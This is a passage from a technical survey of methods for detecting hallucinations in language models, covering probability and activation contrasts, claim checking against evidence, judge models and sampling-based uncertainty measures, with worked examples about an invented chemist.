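The rules give quite different results on the same tokens. The table below adds "notebook", with a probability of 0.10 in both readings, and assumes the informed model now gives "1957" a higher probability than "1962".

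| Token | Without facts | With facts | Unsupported under the two-model rule? | CSR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.30 | 0.02 | Yes | 3.25 | −0.28 |
| Manchester | 0.30 | 0.90 | No | 0.09 | +0.60 |
| the | 0.99 | 0.95 | No | 5.10 | −0.04 |
| notebook | 0.10 | 0.10 | No | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Filippova's rule does not flag "the" as hallucinated because the model given the facts still predicts it. Subtraction gives the word a score near zero, and CoCo would not score it at all.

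Xie and colleagues compared CoCo with human judgments of whether summaries agreed with their sources. With whole sentences masked, Spearman's correlation was 0.52 for 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.39 for another 1,200 summaries of articles from the same outlets, and 0.23 for 239 very short summaries from a dataset called XSUM. ROUGE-L, which matches the words in each summary against one written by a person, had correlations of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.11. CoCo's correlations were about twice as high, but still weak on XSUM. They are for whole summaries, so they don't measure how often CoCo finds the right word.

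Xie and colleagues give an example of scores for single words. The source says that Tiger Woods completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday, and the summary says that "the American" did so. CoCo gives "Monday" 0.63, "Augusta" 0.41 and "American" only 0.03. The researchers count "American" as an inconsistency because the source doesn't give Woods's nationality. This is defensible as a judgment of faithfulness, but Woods is American, so a detector of factual hallucinations would be wrong to flag the word.

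The score is low because the model could guess "American" without the relevant parts of the source, so restoring them added little. The same would happen with any fact that a model already knows well, and free completions by good models contain many such facts. A fall in probability therefore seems a safer warning sign than the lack of a rise.

### Distributions and activations

More recent detectors compare more than the probability of the token the model wrote. Most apply to *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers with retrieved documents in its prompt. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) compares a model's probabilities for every possible next token when the prompt contains the retrieved documents and when it contains random, irrelevant ones. It measures the distance between the two distributions in a way that treats tokens with similar meanings as close together.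 If swapping the documents makes little difference, the model is presumably not using them, and LUMINA counts this as a sign of hallucination. It combines this with a second signal, which is higher when the model's prediction is still changing in its late layers. Yeh and colleagues interpret these late changes as reliance on internal knowledge.

On HalluRAG, a question-answering dataset, LUMINA's AUROC for whole responses ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 across models. On RAGTruth, which also includes summaries and descriptions of data, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. Yeh and colleagues then degraded the evidence by removing up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents and adding up to 30% of those sentences to the random documents. Results were stable for three of the four models, but with Llama2-13B, a measure of precision and recall fell by more than 0.1.

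LUMINA's document signal would give the wrong result for a free completion like the Venn biography. Adding the obituary makes "1957" much more likely and "1962" much less likely. LUMINA measures how far the distribution moves, not whether it moves toward the written token, so it would score "1962" as well grounded. This matters less in RAG, where the model already had the documents when it generated the text and would rarely generate a token they made so improbable.

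*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares activations instead of probabilities. An open model processes the answer with and without the documents, and CORTEX subtracts one set of final-layer activations from the other at each token. A small classifier, trained on tokens labeled by annotators, learns which changes accompany hallucinations, so CORTEX doesn't need a rule about whether a rise, a fall or no change is suspicious.

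With any method of this kind, once an answer has stated a fact from the documents, later tokens can rely on the answer itself, so the documents no longer make much difference to them. CORTEX corrects for this by estimating how much of each token's change came through earlier tokens. This reliance on earlier tokens can also hide errors. If Venn's biography mentioned 1962 again, the second "1962" might be probable both with and without the obituary, because the model could copy it from the first.

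In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, CORTEX's AUROC for single tokens was 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the best competitor, RAGLens, which processes the answer only once, with the documents. The contrast may not be the main reason for this lead. Furumai and colleagues also tested the parts of CORTEX separately, using the model Qwen3-8B and *average precision*, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. The difference between activations alone scored 0.47, compared with 0.46 for RAGLens and 0.42 for a simpler single-pass probe. Correcting for earlier tokens raised the score to 0.53, and smoothing the scores of neighboring tokens, since annotators usually mark whole phrases, raised it to 0.59.

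### Access to probabilities and evidence

Unlike self-contrast, all these methods need token probabilities or activations, which many commercial services hide. The usual solution is to run the text through an open model. Xie and colleagues deliberately scored summaries with a separate model, and CORTEX treats every answer as if it came from a closed model. Yeh and colleagues found that LUMINA often worked well when one model scored another's answers, including answers by GPT-4. But scoring the text without the facts then measures how likely it was under the open model, not under the model that wrote it. Measuring the latter was part of the appeal of using one model throughout.

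Good evidence is harder to obtain. Without annotators to prepare the facts, REFIND has to find them with a single search based on the question. The five short passages it retrieves may cover only a few of the claims in a long biography, and REFIND would flag most of the others. Lee and Yu acknowledge that retrieval errors can lead to wrong verdicts, and a retrieved passage can itself be false. Furumai and colleagues say that CORTEX isn't intended for claims that a model makes from memory alone, which excludes most free completions unless someone first finds documents about them.

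### Switching off layers while the model writes

A related contrast needs no documents. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared a model with a copy of itself that had some layers disabled, and used the result to choose tokens during writing. Earlier research had traced the recall of facts mainly to *MLP modules*, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time, in the middle of the model. Ryu and colleagues disabled these modules in one group of neighboring layers after another to see which group's loss most reduced the probability of correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was layers 12–18. Their signal for a candidate token v is

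δ(v) = log p_full(v) − log p_disabled(v)

with the same prompt and earlier tokens in both terms. The gap was near zero for grammatical words and larger for names, numbers and other factual content. Hallucinated tokens had unusually large gaps more often than other tokens did.

Their method, DESCAPE, therefore rewards moderate gaps and penalizes extreme ones. It keeps several possible continuations at once and adjusts the log-probability of each candidate token, adding 0.3 if the gap is between 0.5 and 3 and subtracting half the excess if the gap is above 3. (A gap of 3 means the token is about 20 times as probable with the layers working.) If one candidate has a gap of 5 and another a gap of 2, the first loses 1.0 and the second gains 0.3, so the first must originally be about 3.7 times as probable as the second to rank above it. When asked which country in Northern Europe had the best scores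 since 2015 in PISA, an international test of school students, Llama normally answered Finland, but with DESCAPE it correctly answered Estonia.

Running the model twice for every token would be slow, so Ryu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the gap from a single run. In their speed test, DESCAPE took 10% longer per token than ordinary generation. Its effect on accuracy varied by model and task. The share of claims that a reference source supported rose from 47% to 67% in biographies written by Llama, but by only 0.9 percentage points in Mistral's and 0.1 in Qwen's. On a set of short factual questions, Llama's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 10.1% to 1.8%, partly because its answers grew longer and stopped matching the expected wording.

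Ryu and colleagues note that the signal doesn't distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from failures to use knowledge the model has. DESCAPE mainly addresses the second kind, as in the Estonia example. If the year an obscure chemist joined a laboratory never appeared in the training text, disabling layers can't reveal it.

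## Checking each claim against outside evidence

Self-contrast and probability contrast both need facts from outside the model, such as annotated events or an obituary. Anyone who has those facts could check each of the model's claims against them directly, without working out how the model would have written the passage, or how probable each word would have been, if the prompt had included them.

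Some researchers hold that only outside evidence can show a statement to be false. The best argument for this is a thought experiment. Suppose two worlds differ only in when an invented chemist, Clara Venn, joined the Harwell laboratory: 1957 in the first and 1962 in the second. No document that depends on the year reached the training data in either world, so the model is identical in both, as are its token probabilities, activations and answers to repeated questions. But the sentence "She joined the Harwell laboratory in 1962" is false in the first world and true in the second. Nobody could tell which world they were in by examining the model alone, but they could by checking a record of Venn's career.

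The argument is weaker for well-documented facts, because the training text depends on what happened and the model's internal signals can therefore carry some information about the truth. A model that has learned a popular misconception may still repeat it consistently and with high probability. Contradictions within a text are an exception to the general claim, because a reader needs no outside source to reject a biography in which Venn is born in 1931 and graduates in 1930.

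### Unsupported names and entailment

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, built an early test of this kind, called FactualityPrompts. Models continued about 16,000 opening sentences. Some were true ("One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath") and others were false ("Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol"). After setting aside continuations that contained no facts, such as opinions, Lee and colleagues compared the rest with Wikipedia and calculated two scores:

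named-entity error = names missing from the Wikipedia page / all names in the continuation

entailment ratio = continuations that Wikipedia sentences support / all continuations

For the first score, software finds the named entities in the text, such as people and places. A partial match is enough, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". For the second, the software picks the Wikipedia sentences most similar to the continuation, and an entailment model tests whether they support it. A neutral result counts against the continuation.

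Counting names and dates is easy, but it doesn't check how the text connects them. Suppose the software finds six names and dates in Venn's biography: Clara Venn, Leeds, 1931, Manchester, Harwell and 1962. Only 1962 is missing from her obituary, so the error is 1/6, or 17%. The sentence "Clara Venn was born in Manchester in 1957 and studied at Leeds" would have an error of 0%, because the obituary contains every name and date in it, even though all three claims are false. The entailment ratio can catch such a rearrangement because the entailment model evaluates the whole sentence.

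Larger models did better on both scores. With ordinary random sampling after true openings, the named-entity error was 64% for a model with 126 million parameters and 33% for one with 530 billion. False openings raised the larger model's error to 40%. Its entailment ratio after true openings was only 12%, but the other 88% of its continuations weren't necessarily false, since many may have made claims that the selected sentences didn't cover.

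Always choosing the most probable token cut the large model's named-entity error to 21% and raised its entailment ratio to 32%. But it also made the text repetitive. After the opening about lung cancer, the model kept repeating the same sentence about American Cancer Society estimates. If the first copy of a sentence is supported, further copies don't lower the score, even though they tell the reader nothing new.

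Lee and colleagues also had people fact-check 200 continuations. The entailment ratio correlated at 0.81 with one researcher's labels, but at only 0.47 with a majority vote that included two crowd workers.

### From a passage to a score

Later methods check atomic claims instead of names or whole continuations. Venn's biography contains the sentence "She studied chemistry at Manchester and joined the Harwell laboratory in 1962", and a typical claim checker would process it in five steps:

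1. *Split.* A language model divides the sentence into "She studied chemistry at Manchester", "She joined the Harwell laboratory" and "She joined the Harwell laboratory in 1962".
2. *Make each claim stand alone.* "She" becomes "Clara Venn", since a search for "She joined the Harwell laboratory" could return passages about anyone.
3. *Retrieve evidence.* A search of an encyclopedia, a database or the web returns the passages most likely to confirm or refute each claim.
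4. *Judge.* A language model or an entailment model compares each claim with the passages. Here it should accept the first two claims and reject the third.
5. *Combine.* A formula turns the verdicts into a score for the whole response.

The best-known method of this kind is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023. As Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe it, the judge in FActScore is a language model supplied with passages from a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

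FActScore = supported claims / all claims

The obituary supports four of the six claims in Venn's biography, but not the 1962 date or the notebook, so the biography's FActScore is 4/6, or 0.67.

This formula measures only the precision of the text. If a second model writes just "Clara Venn was a chemist", it scores 1/1, or 1.00, and ranks above the first model despite giving the reader much less information.

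SAFE, a successor that researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2024, looks up claims with web searches. Its creators paired it with a score that also rewards the amount of correct information:

precision = S/(S + N)  recall = min(S/K, 1)

Here S is the number of supported claims, N is the number of unsupported ones, and K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. The score, F1@K, uses the same F1 formula as ROUGE-L to combine precision and recall, and is 0 if S is 0. With K set to 6, the one-sentence answer has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/6, so it scores 0.29. The full biography's precision and recall are both 4/6, so it scores 0.67.

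However, the ranking depends on K. If K is 1, the short answer scores 1.00 and the biography 0.80. This version of recall also measures only the number of supported claims, so six trivial ones would give full recall at K = 6 even if the answer left out everything important about Venn's life. *HalluLens*, with its fixed target of 32 supported claims, has the same limitation.

### Flagging a response for one contradicted claim

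An average score can hide a serious error. If a medical answer contains 49 true claims and one wrong dose, its FActScore is 0.98. Oukelmoun and colleagues designed HallDetect to flag a response even if only one of its claims is contradicted. It checks the response against a document that the user supplies, so it measures faithfulness to that document, but the same scoring could work with retrieved evidence.

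A language model first extracts the claims. A separate entailment model then compares each claim with pieces of the document. For each claim c, HallDetect finds the piece that most strongly supports it and, independently, the piece that most strongly contradicts it:

Score(c) = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The score for a whole response with n claims is

FED = 1 − (Score(c₁) × … × Score(cₙ))^(1/n)

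unless any claim has a score of 0 or less, in which case FED is 1. HallDetect flags the response if FED is above 0.5. With invented probabilities, three of the claims about Venn might score as follows:

| Claim | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Venn was born in Leeds | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Clara Venn joined Harwell in 1962 | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.93 |
| Clara Venn filled a notebook with drawings of clouds | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

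The negative score for 1962 sets FED to 1, whatever the rest of the biography contains. If an editor corrected the date, five claims would score 0.95 and the notebook claim would still score 0.01. FED would be 0.56, and HallDetect would still flag the response, although nothing in the obituary contradicts the response. In a longer biography with nine claims at 0.95, the same notebook claim would give an FED of 0.40 and the response would pass.

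Oukelmoun and colleagues describe their rule as flagging a response for a single confidently contradicted claim, but the formula doesn't require confidence. If the notebook claim had 0.02 for support and 0.03 for contradiction, its score would be −0.01 and FED would jump to 1 at any length. A tiny change in two near-zero probabilities can therefore change the verdict.

HallDetect was tested on four sets of responses with human or constructed labels, using each of three small language models in turn to extract the claims. For comparison, the same entailment model was given the whole document and the whole response at once. In the table, F1 combines a detector's precision and recall as F1@K does for a text. The ranges show how results varied across the three extraction models.

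| Benchmark | HallDetect precision | HallDetect recall | HallDetect F1 | Whole-text F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (news summaries) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64 |
| FalseSum (summaries with planted errors) | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.47 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.29 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.43 |

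On the news summaries, the whole-text check had a precision of 0.83 but caught only 52% of the hallucinated summaries. HallDetect caught nearly all of them but raised many more false alarms. This is good evidence that a classifier can miss a single wrong detail when it judges a whole text. It doesn't show that splitting the text caused the higher detection rate, because HallDetect also divides the document into pieces, and Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

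The F1 scores make a detector that flags almost everything look better than it is. If half the summaries in a set contain hallucinations, a program that flags all of them has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which isn't far below HallDetect's results on news. On the dialogue summaries, HallDetect raised more than three false alarms for every hallucinated summary it caught. An auditor who reads every flagged text anyway might accept that rate, but it would make a chatbot that blocks every flagged answer close to useless.

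### Checking a sentence before it ends

Claim checkers normally work on finished sentences. A checker that worked earlier could steer the model away from an error while it was still writing. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained an entailment model for this purpose in *PrefixNLI*. Its input is the text the model has generated so far, which they call a prefix.

A fragment such as "She joined the Harwell laboratory in" makes no complete claim, so Harary and colleagues had to adapt the definition of entailment. Under their definition, a document entails a fragment if it supports at least one sensible way of finishing it. Venn's obituary entails the fragment above because it supports the ending "1957". It also entails "She joined the Harwell laboratory in 19", but not "She joined the Harwell laboratory in 1962", because no ending can correct the year.

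This definition let them build test sets without labeling each fragment by hand. They took summaries in which the first unsupported span was known, then counted fragments ending before that span as entailed and fragments containing all of it as not entailed. They left out fragments that end partway through the span, because the annotations don't show which word makes the error unavoidable. The two test sets come from RAGTruth, where people marked errors that models had made, and SummEdits, where a language model had altered a correct summary.

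Training on complete texts produced MiniTrue, and further training on fragments produced MiniTruePrefixes, which has 1 billion parameters. MiniTruePrefixes was compared with MiniTrue and with MiniCheck, another small fact-checking model. The figures are F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for detecting unsupported fragments.

| Model | Fragments from SummEdits | Fragments from RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.9 | 33.3 |
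| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

Training on fragments helped most early in a sentence. When a fragment covered less than a third of its sentence, MiniTruePrefixes scored 27.0 and MiniTrue scored 4.9. Still, 27.0 is low, and so is the score of 47.6 on errors that models made on their own. The SummEdits fragments are probably easier because Harary and colleagues included equal numbers of supported and unsupported fragments at each length.

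MiniTruePrefixes can also guide a model as it writes summaries. It penalizes a candidate for the next token if adding that token would produce a fragment with a low probability of entailment, which makes the model less likely to choose it. In one example, the model chose the name "Nicky", which the source supported, over "Jeremy", which it had originally favored. Earlier methods provisionally finished the summary for every candidate and then checked the result, which took much longer and could penalize a good token for an error in the provisional ending. With guidance from MiniTruePrefixes, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched the faithfulness of an 8-billion-parameter one while using half the memory.

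A summarizer has its source document before it starts. To guide a free completion the same way, the software would have to find evidence about Venn before the model generated any claims about her, or search again as new subjects came up.

### Judge models and the human continuation

Some evaluators ask a large language model to judge the whole continuation instead of splitting it into claims. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, used such a judge at Meta to train a small model with 1.4 billion parameters to write more factually. The small model receives a prefix from a web document and writes the next 128 tokens. The judge labels the result "No Hallucination", "Possible Hallucination" or "Definite Hallucination", for a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0. The judge's prompt also contains the human-written text that followed the prefix in the original document,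 with an instruction to treat it as accurate.

Before training, Tan and colleagues tried three judge models and several versions of the instructions on 200 items. They also ran the judges without the reference, on both the model's continuations and the human ones. The table shows the share of continuations labeled as definite hallucinations under the instructions they chose, or the nearest equivalent where the judge had no reference.

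| Judge | Human text, no reference | Model text, no reference | Model text, human text as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 43% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 10% | 25% |

The column for human text is a useful check on the judges. GPT-OSS-120B found definite hallucinations in one in five human continuations, and GPT-4o in one in fifty. Web documents contain falsehoods, but the two judges can't both be right about the same 200 texts. Llama 3 70B found none in the human text, but it also labeled far fewer of the small model's continuations as definitely false.

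Adding the reference made GPT-4o and Llama much more likely to report a definite hallucination. Tan and colleagues conclude, partly from reading some of the verdicts themselves, that judges perform better with a reference. The counts alone can't show this, because a judge given the human text may catch a wrong date it would otherwise have missed, or it may flag a harmless difference from that text.

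The wording of the instructions mattered even more. When all the judges had the reference, GPT-4o flagged definite hallucinations in 94% of the model's continuations under the strictest instructions and in 44% under the most lenient. The strictest instructions also required the continuation to follow logically from the prefix, so they penalized incoherence as well as falsehood. A published hallucination rate from a judge model therefore means little without the judge's prompt.

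Tan and colleagues judged GPT-4o the most reliable of the three but trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with GPT-4o more often than Llama did when judging model text. Training raised the small model's factuality score on held-out web documents from 36.6 to 63.5 out of 100, but the same judge with the same instructions produced both the training reward and this score, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what that judge accepts. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions scored without a judge, also rose, but by much less, from 22.4% to 27.7%.

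The score may also be a poor measure of knowledge because it gives each continuation a single label, which can't distinguish a text with one error in 20 claims from a text with one error in two. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32.4 on the web documents, below the untrained small model's 36.6, although it did better on TruthfulQA. Perhaps the larger model's continuations contained more specific claims and so gave the judge more to reject.

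### Errors in splitting, evidence and judgment

A claim checker can fail at every step, and the remedy for one failure sometimes causes another.

How the text is split into claims affects the score even when every verdict is right. If the extraction model leaves "joined Harwell in 1962" as one claim, Venn's biography has three supported claims out of five, and its FActScore falls from 0.67 to 0.60. A more serious failure occurs when the extraction model corrects the text. If it has learned the true date, it may list the claim as "Clara Venn joined Harwell in 1957", which removes the error before the claim is checked. Oukelmoun and colleagues guard against this by instructing the model to copy claims word for word.

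Exact copying leaves pronouns in place. "She joined the Harwell laboratory in 1962" may be compared with a passage about another woman, and the entailment model may wrongly find a contradiction. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns separated from the names they refer to as the main bottleneck in HallDetect. Replacing each pronoun with a name would help, but the extraction model would then have to rewrite the claim and could change more than the pronoun. A compromise would be to allow only that substitution and have software confirm that the other words match the original.

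Missing evidence is harder to fix. For FactualityPrompts, Lee and colleagues avoided searching for the right Wikipedia page by taking their prompts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which annotators had already matched sentences to pages. This doesn't work for text such as a chatbot's new biography, which has no page matched in advance. Even on the right page, the software may pick the wrong sentence, so Lee and colleagues selected one sentence that shared distinctive words with the claim and another that was close to it in meaning.

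HallDetect divides a long document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, 31 pieces in all, and compares every claim with every piece. A large piece can support a claim whose evidence is spread over several paragraphs, while a small one can isolate a single contradicting sentence. But using more pieces gives the entailment model more chances to report a false contradiction, and one strong false contradiction is enough to cancel the support from another piece.

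Better selection of evidence can't help if no page discusses the subject. Web search covers more people and events than Wikipedia, but it also returns unreliable pages, some of which may repeat the error being checked. Many scores count a claim without evidence as unsupported, which makes models appear to state more falsehoods about obscure people than they do. A checker with three verdicts can at least separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention.

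The judge's mistakes accumulate over a long text. Suppose it has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently of the others, and one rejected claim is enough to flag a response. A completely true response with 10 claims then has a 40% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance. Requiring two independent checks to agree before rejecting a claim would reduce the false alarms but let some real errors through.

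Small specialized classifiers are one alternative to large judges. Oukelmoun and colleagues asked three compressed language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reason about each of the news summaries and give a verdict. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, while HallDetect, which used the same models only to extract claims, scored between 0.73 and 0.77. All three models date from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how a strong current model would perform as a judge. Oukelmoun and colleagues also didn't compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, its closest competitor, and they call that comparison the most important next experiment.

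### Error rates in system cards

Developers publish some error rates in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI has used a form of claim checking on responses to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An AI model with web access looks for incorrect claims. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, released that December, and the news site Aigazine reported these results from it:

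| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns describe the same texts, but the error rate looks much worse in the second. If errors were independent and all major, a rate of 0.8% per claim would produce a rate of 5.8% per response when each response contained about seven claims. Real responses probably contain more claims than that, with several errors in some responses and minor errors in others. The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had more such responses than GPT-5.

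Anthropic treats factual error as one part of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested for factual hallucinations alongside properties such as resistance to false premises, and the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure. Anthropic also uses *closed-book* questions, which a model must answer from memory. The error rate on these is a share of test questions, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.8%, which is a share of the claims in everyday answers. Most of those claims are presumably easy to get right.

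Closed-book tests also show how much a model's error rate depends on its willingness to answer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score was slightly lower. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether the score counts correct answers, errors, or both. The paper that introduced SAFE added recall to precision because of the same trade-off between saying more and being wrong more often.

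Rates from different years can't be reliably compared either. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because graders, datasets and other details change. The same caution applies to factuality scores. The 0.8% figure describes a model that is now a year old, and a stricter grader could have produced a higher rate from the same responses.

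Readers also can't tell from a low error rate which answers to doubt. In July 2026, Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Outside evidence could show whether each answer was wrong, but a detector with access to the model's uncertainty might have flagged these answers before anyone searched.

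## Reading the model's own signs of uncertainty

Even when no evidence about a claim is available, a detector can look for signs that the model was uncertain. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why such signs should exist. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer" and almost none on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the model spreads its probability over many professions, so the one it outputs is likely to be wrong.

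Measuring the model's uncertainty partly answers the thought experiment about two worlds that differ only in when Clara Venn, the invented chemist, joined the Harwell laboratory. A detector that examines the model can't determine the year, but it only needs to detect that the model can't either. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 plausible years, the year it writes will be wrong 95% of the time, and flagging it will be a mistake only in the 5% of cases where the guess is right.

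The approach also works where claim checkers have nothing to retrieve, as with obscure people or a company's private documents. Most recent research on detection without a supplied document has taken this approach. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) covered 50 such studies from 2023 to 2025. Only 11 of the methods retrieved outside evidence, while 16 read the model's internals or token probabilities and 23 used only text that models had written.

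### Comparing a passage with other samples

In SelfCheckGPT, a model writes a passage at temperature 0 and then writes more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1, which makes the output more random. Manakul and colleagues used 20 of these samples. The detector checks each sentence of the first passage against every sample. Facts that the model has learned should recur across the samples, while invented details should vary.

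Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to make the comparison. The one needing the least computation only counts words, and flags a sentence if one of its words is rare in the samples. Another uses an entailment model and averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. The most accurate prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the answers, counting "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 3 samples support the sentence about Harwell, 15 don't and 2 get an unclear answer, the sentence scores (15 + 2 × 0.5)/20 = 0.8.

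For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The first three result columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across thresholds. Random guessing scores the share of sentences that the detector is meant to detect.

| Method | Sentences with any error | Entirely false sentences in partly accurate passages | Accurate sentences | Ranking of passages (Spearman) |
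|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 | – |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 20 samples, entailment model | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 20 samples, language model | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia text, language model | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The last row shows how much a reference helps a detector. Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. This made almost no difference in the first column, where errors are so common that there is little room to improve. It helped a good deal with entirely false sentences in otherwise reasonable passages, which is the harder and more realistic task. So the samples provided much, but not all, of the benefit of a reference, and a full article might have helped more.

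Writing 20 extra passages is expensive, but the returns diminish quickly. With only four samples, the correlation for ranking passages was still 0.76.

### Grouping samples by meaning

Two sampled answers can have no words in common and still mean the same thing, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning varies. They aim to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein mutation the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

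The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, according to an entailment model or a general language model.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is low if one meaning dominates and high if the probability is spread over many.

The formula is

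SE = −Σ P(Cₖ) ln P(Cₖ)

where P(Cₖ) is the total probability of the answers in group k, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(Cₖ). Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version worked about as well.

Suppose ten answers to "When did Clara Venn join Harwell?" fall into three groups. Six give 1957, three give 1962 and one gives 1959. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten gave the same year, and would reach its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten gave different years. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.39. Ordinary entropy would count each wording as a separate answer, so ten different ways of saying "1957" could score as high as ten different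 years.

The score applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so it is 0.90 whether the model's biography says 1957 or 1962. It indicates that the date is unreliable, but not whether it is wrong.

The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put the answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was none.

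Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that small perturbations of a model can change the probabilities of its answers considerably, so semantic entropy should come with an estimate of its reliability.

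### Adapting semantic entropy to a biography

A biography makes many claims, and resampling it changes more than the facts. One version might describe Venn's family at the point where another describes her career, which would look like uncertainty but only reflect a different order. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by turning each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
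2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

For the claim that Venn joined Harwell in 1962, one question might be "When did she start at Harwell?" If the new answers are 1957, 1959 and 1962, they and the original claim form three groups, of one, one and two items, with an entropy of 1.04 out of a possible 1.39. Checking all six claims in the biography would take 108 short answers.

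Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims in these texts, 45 were false. Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than two simpler methods that asked GPT-4 to judge the claims. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Poorly targeted questions caused most of the procedure's errors.

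Methods that need less computation may do as well on short answers. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it writes a single answer. The method takes the average and highest entropy and ranks each against tokens from answers known to be correct. The score is the geometric mean of the two ranks. If the average exceeds 80% of those tokens and the highest value exceeds 95%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. Across eight question sets and ten models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need several samples. But the method gives one score per answer, so it can't show which claim in a biography is doubtful.

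### Looking at what would come next

Errors also affect the text that follows them. After a model has given Venn the wrong employer, it may go on to invent colleagues and projects there. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (NAVER Cloud, 2025; published at ACL 2026) uses this tendency to detect hallucinations. In the SelfCheckGPT dataset, a false sentence made later sentences more likely to be false, and the effect grew with the distance between them.

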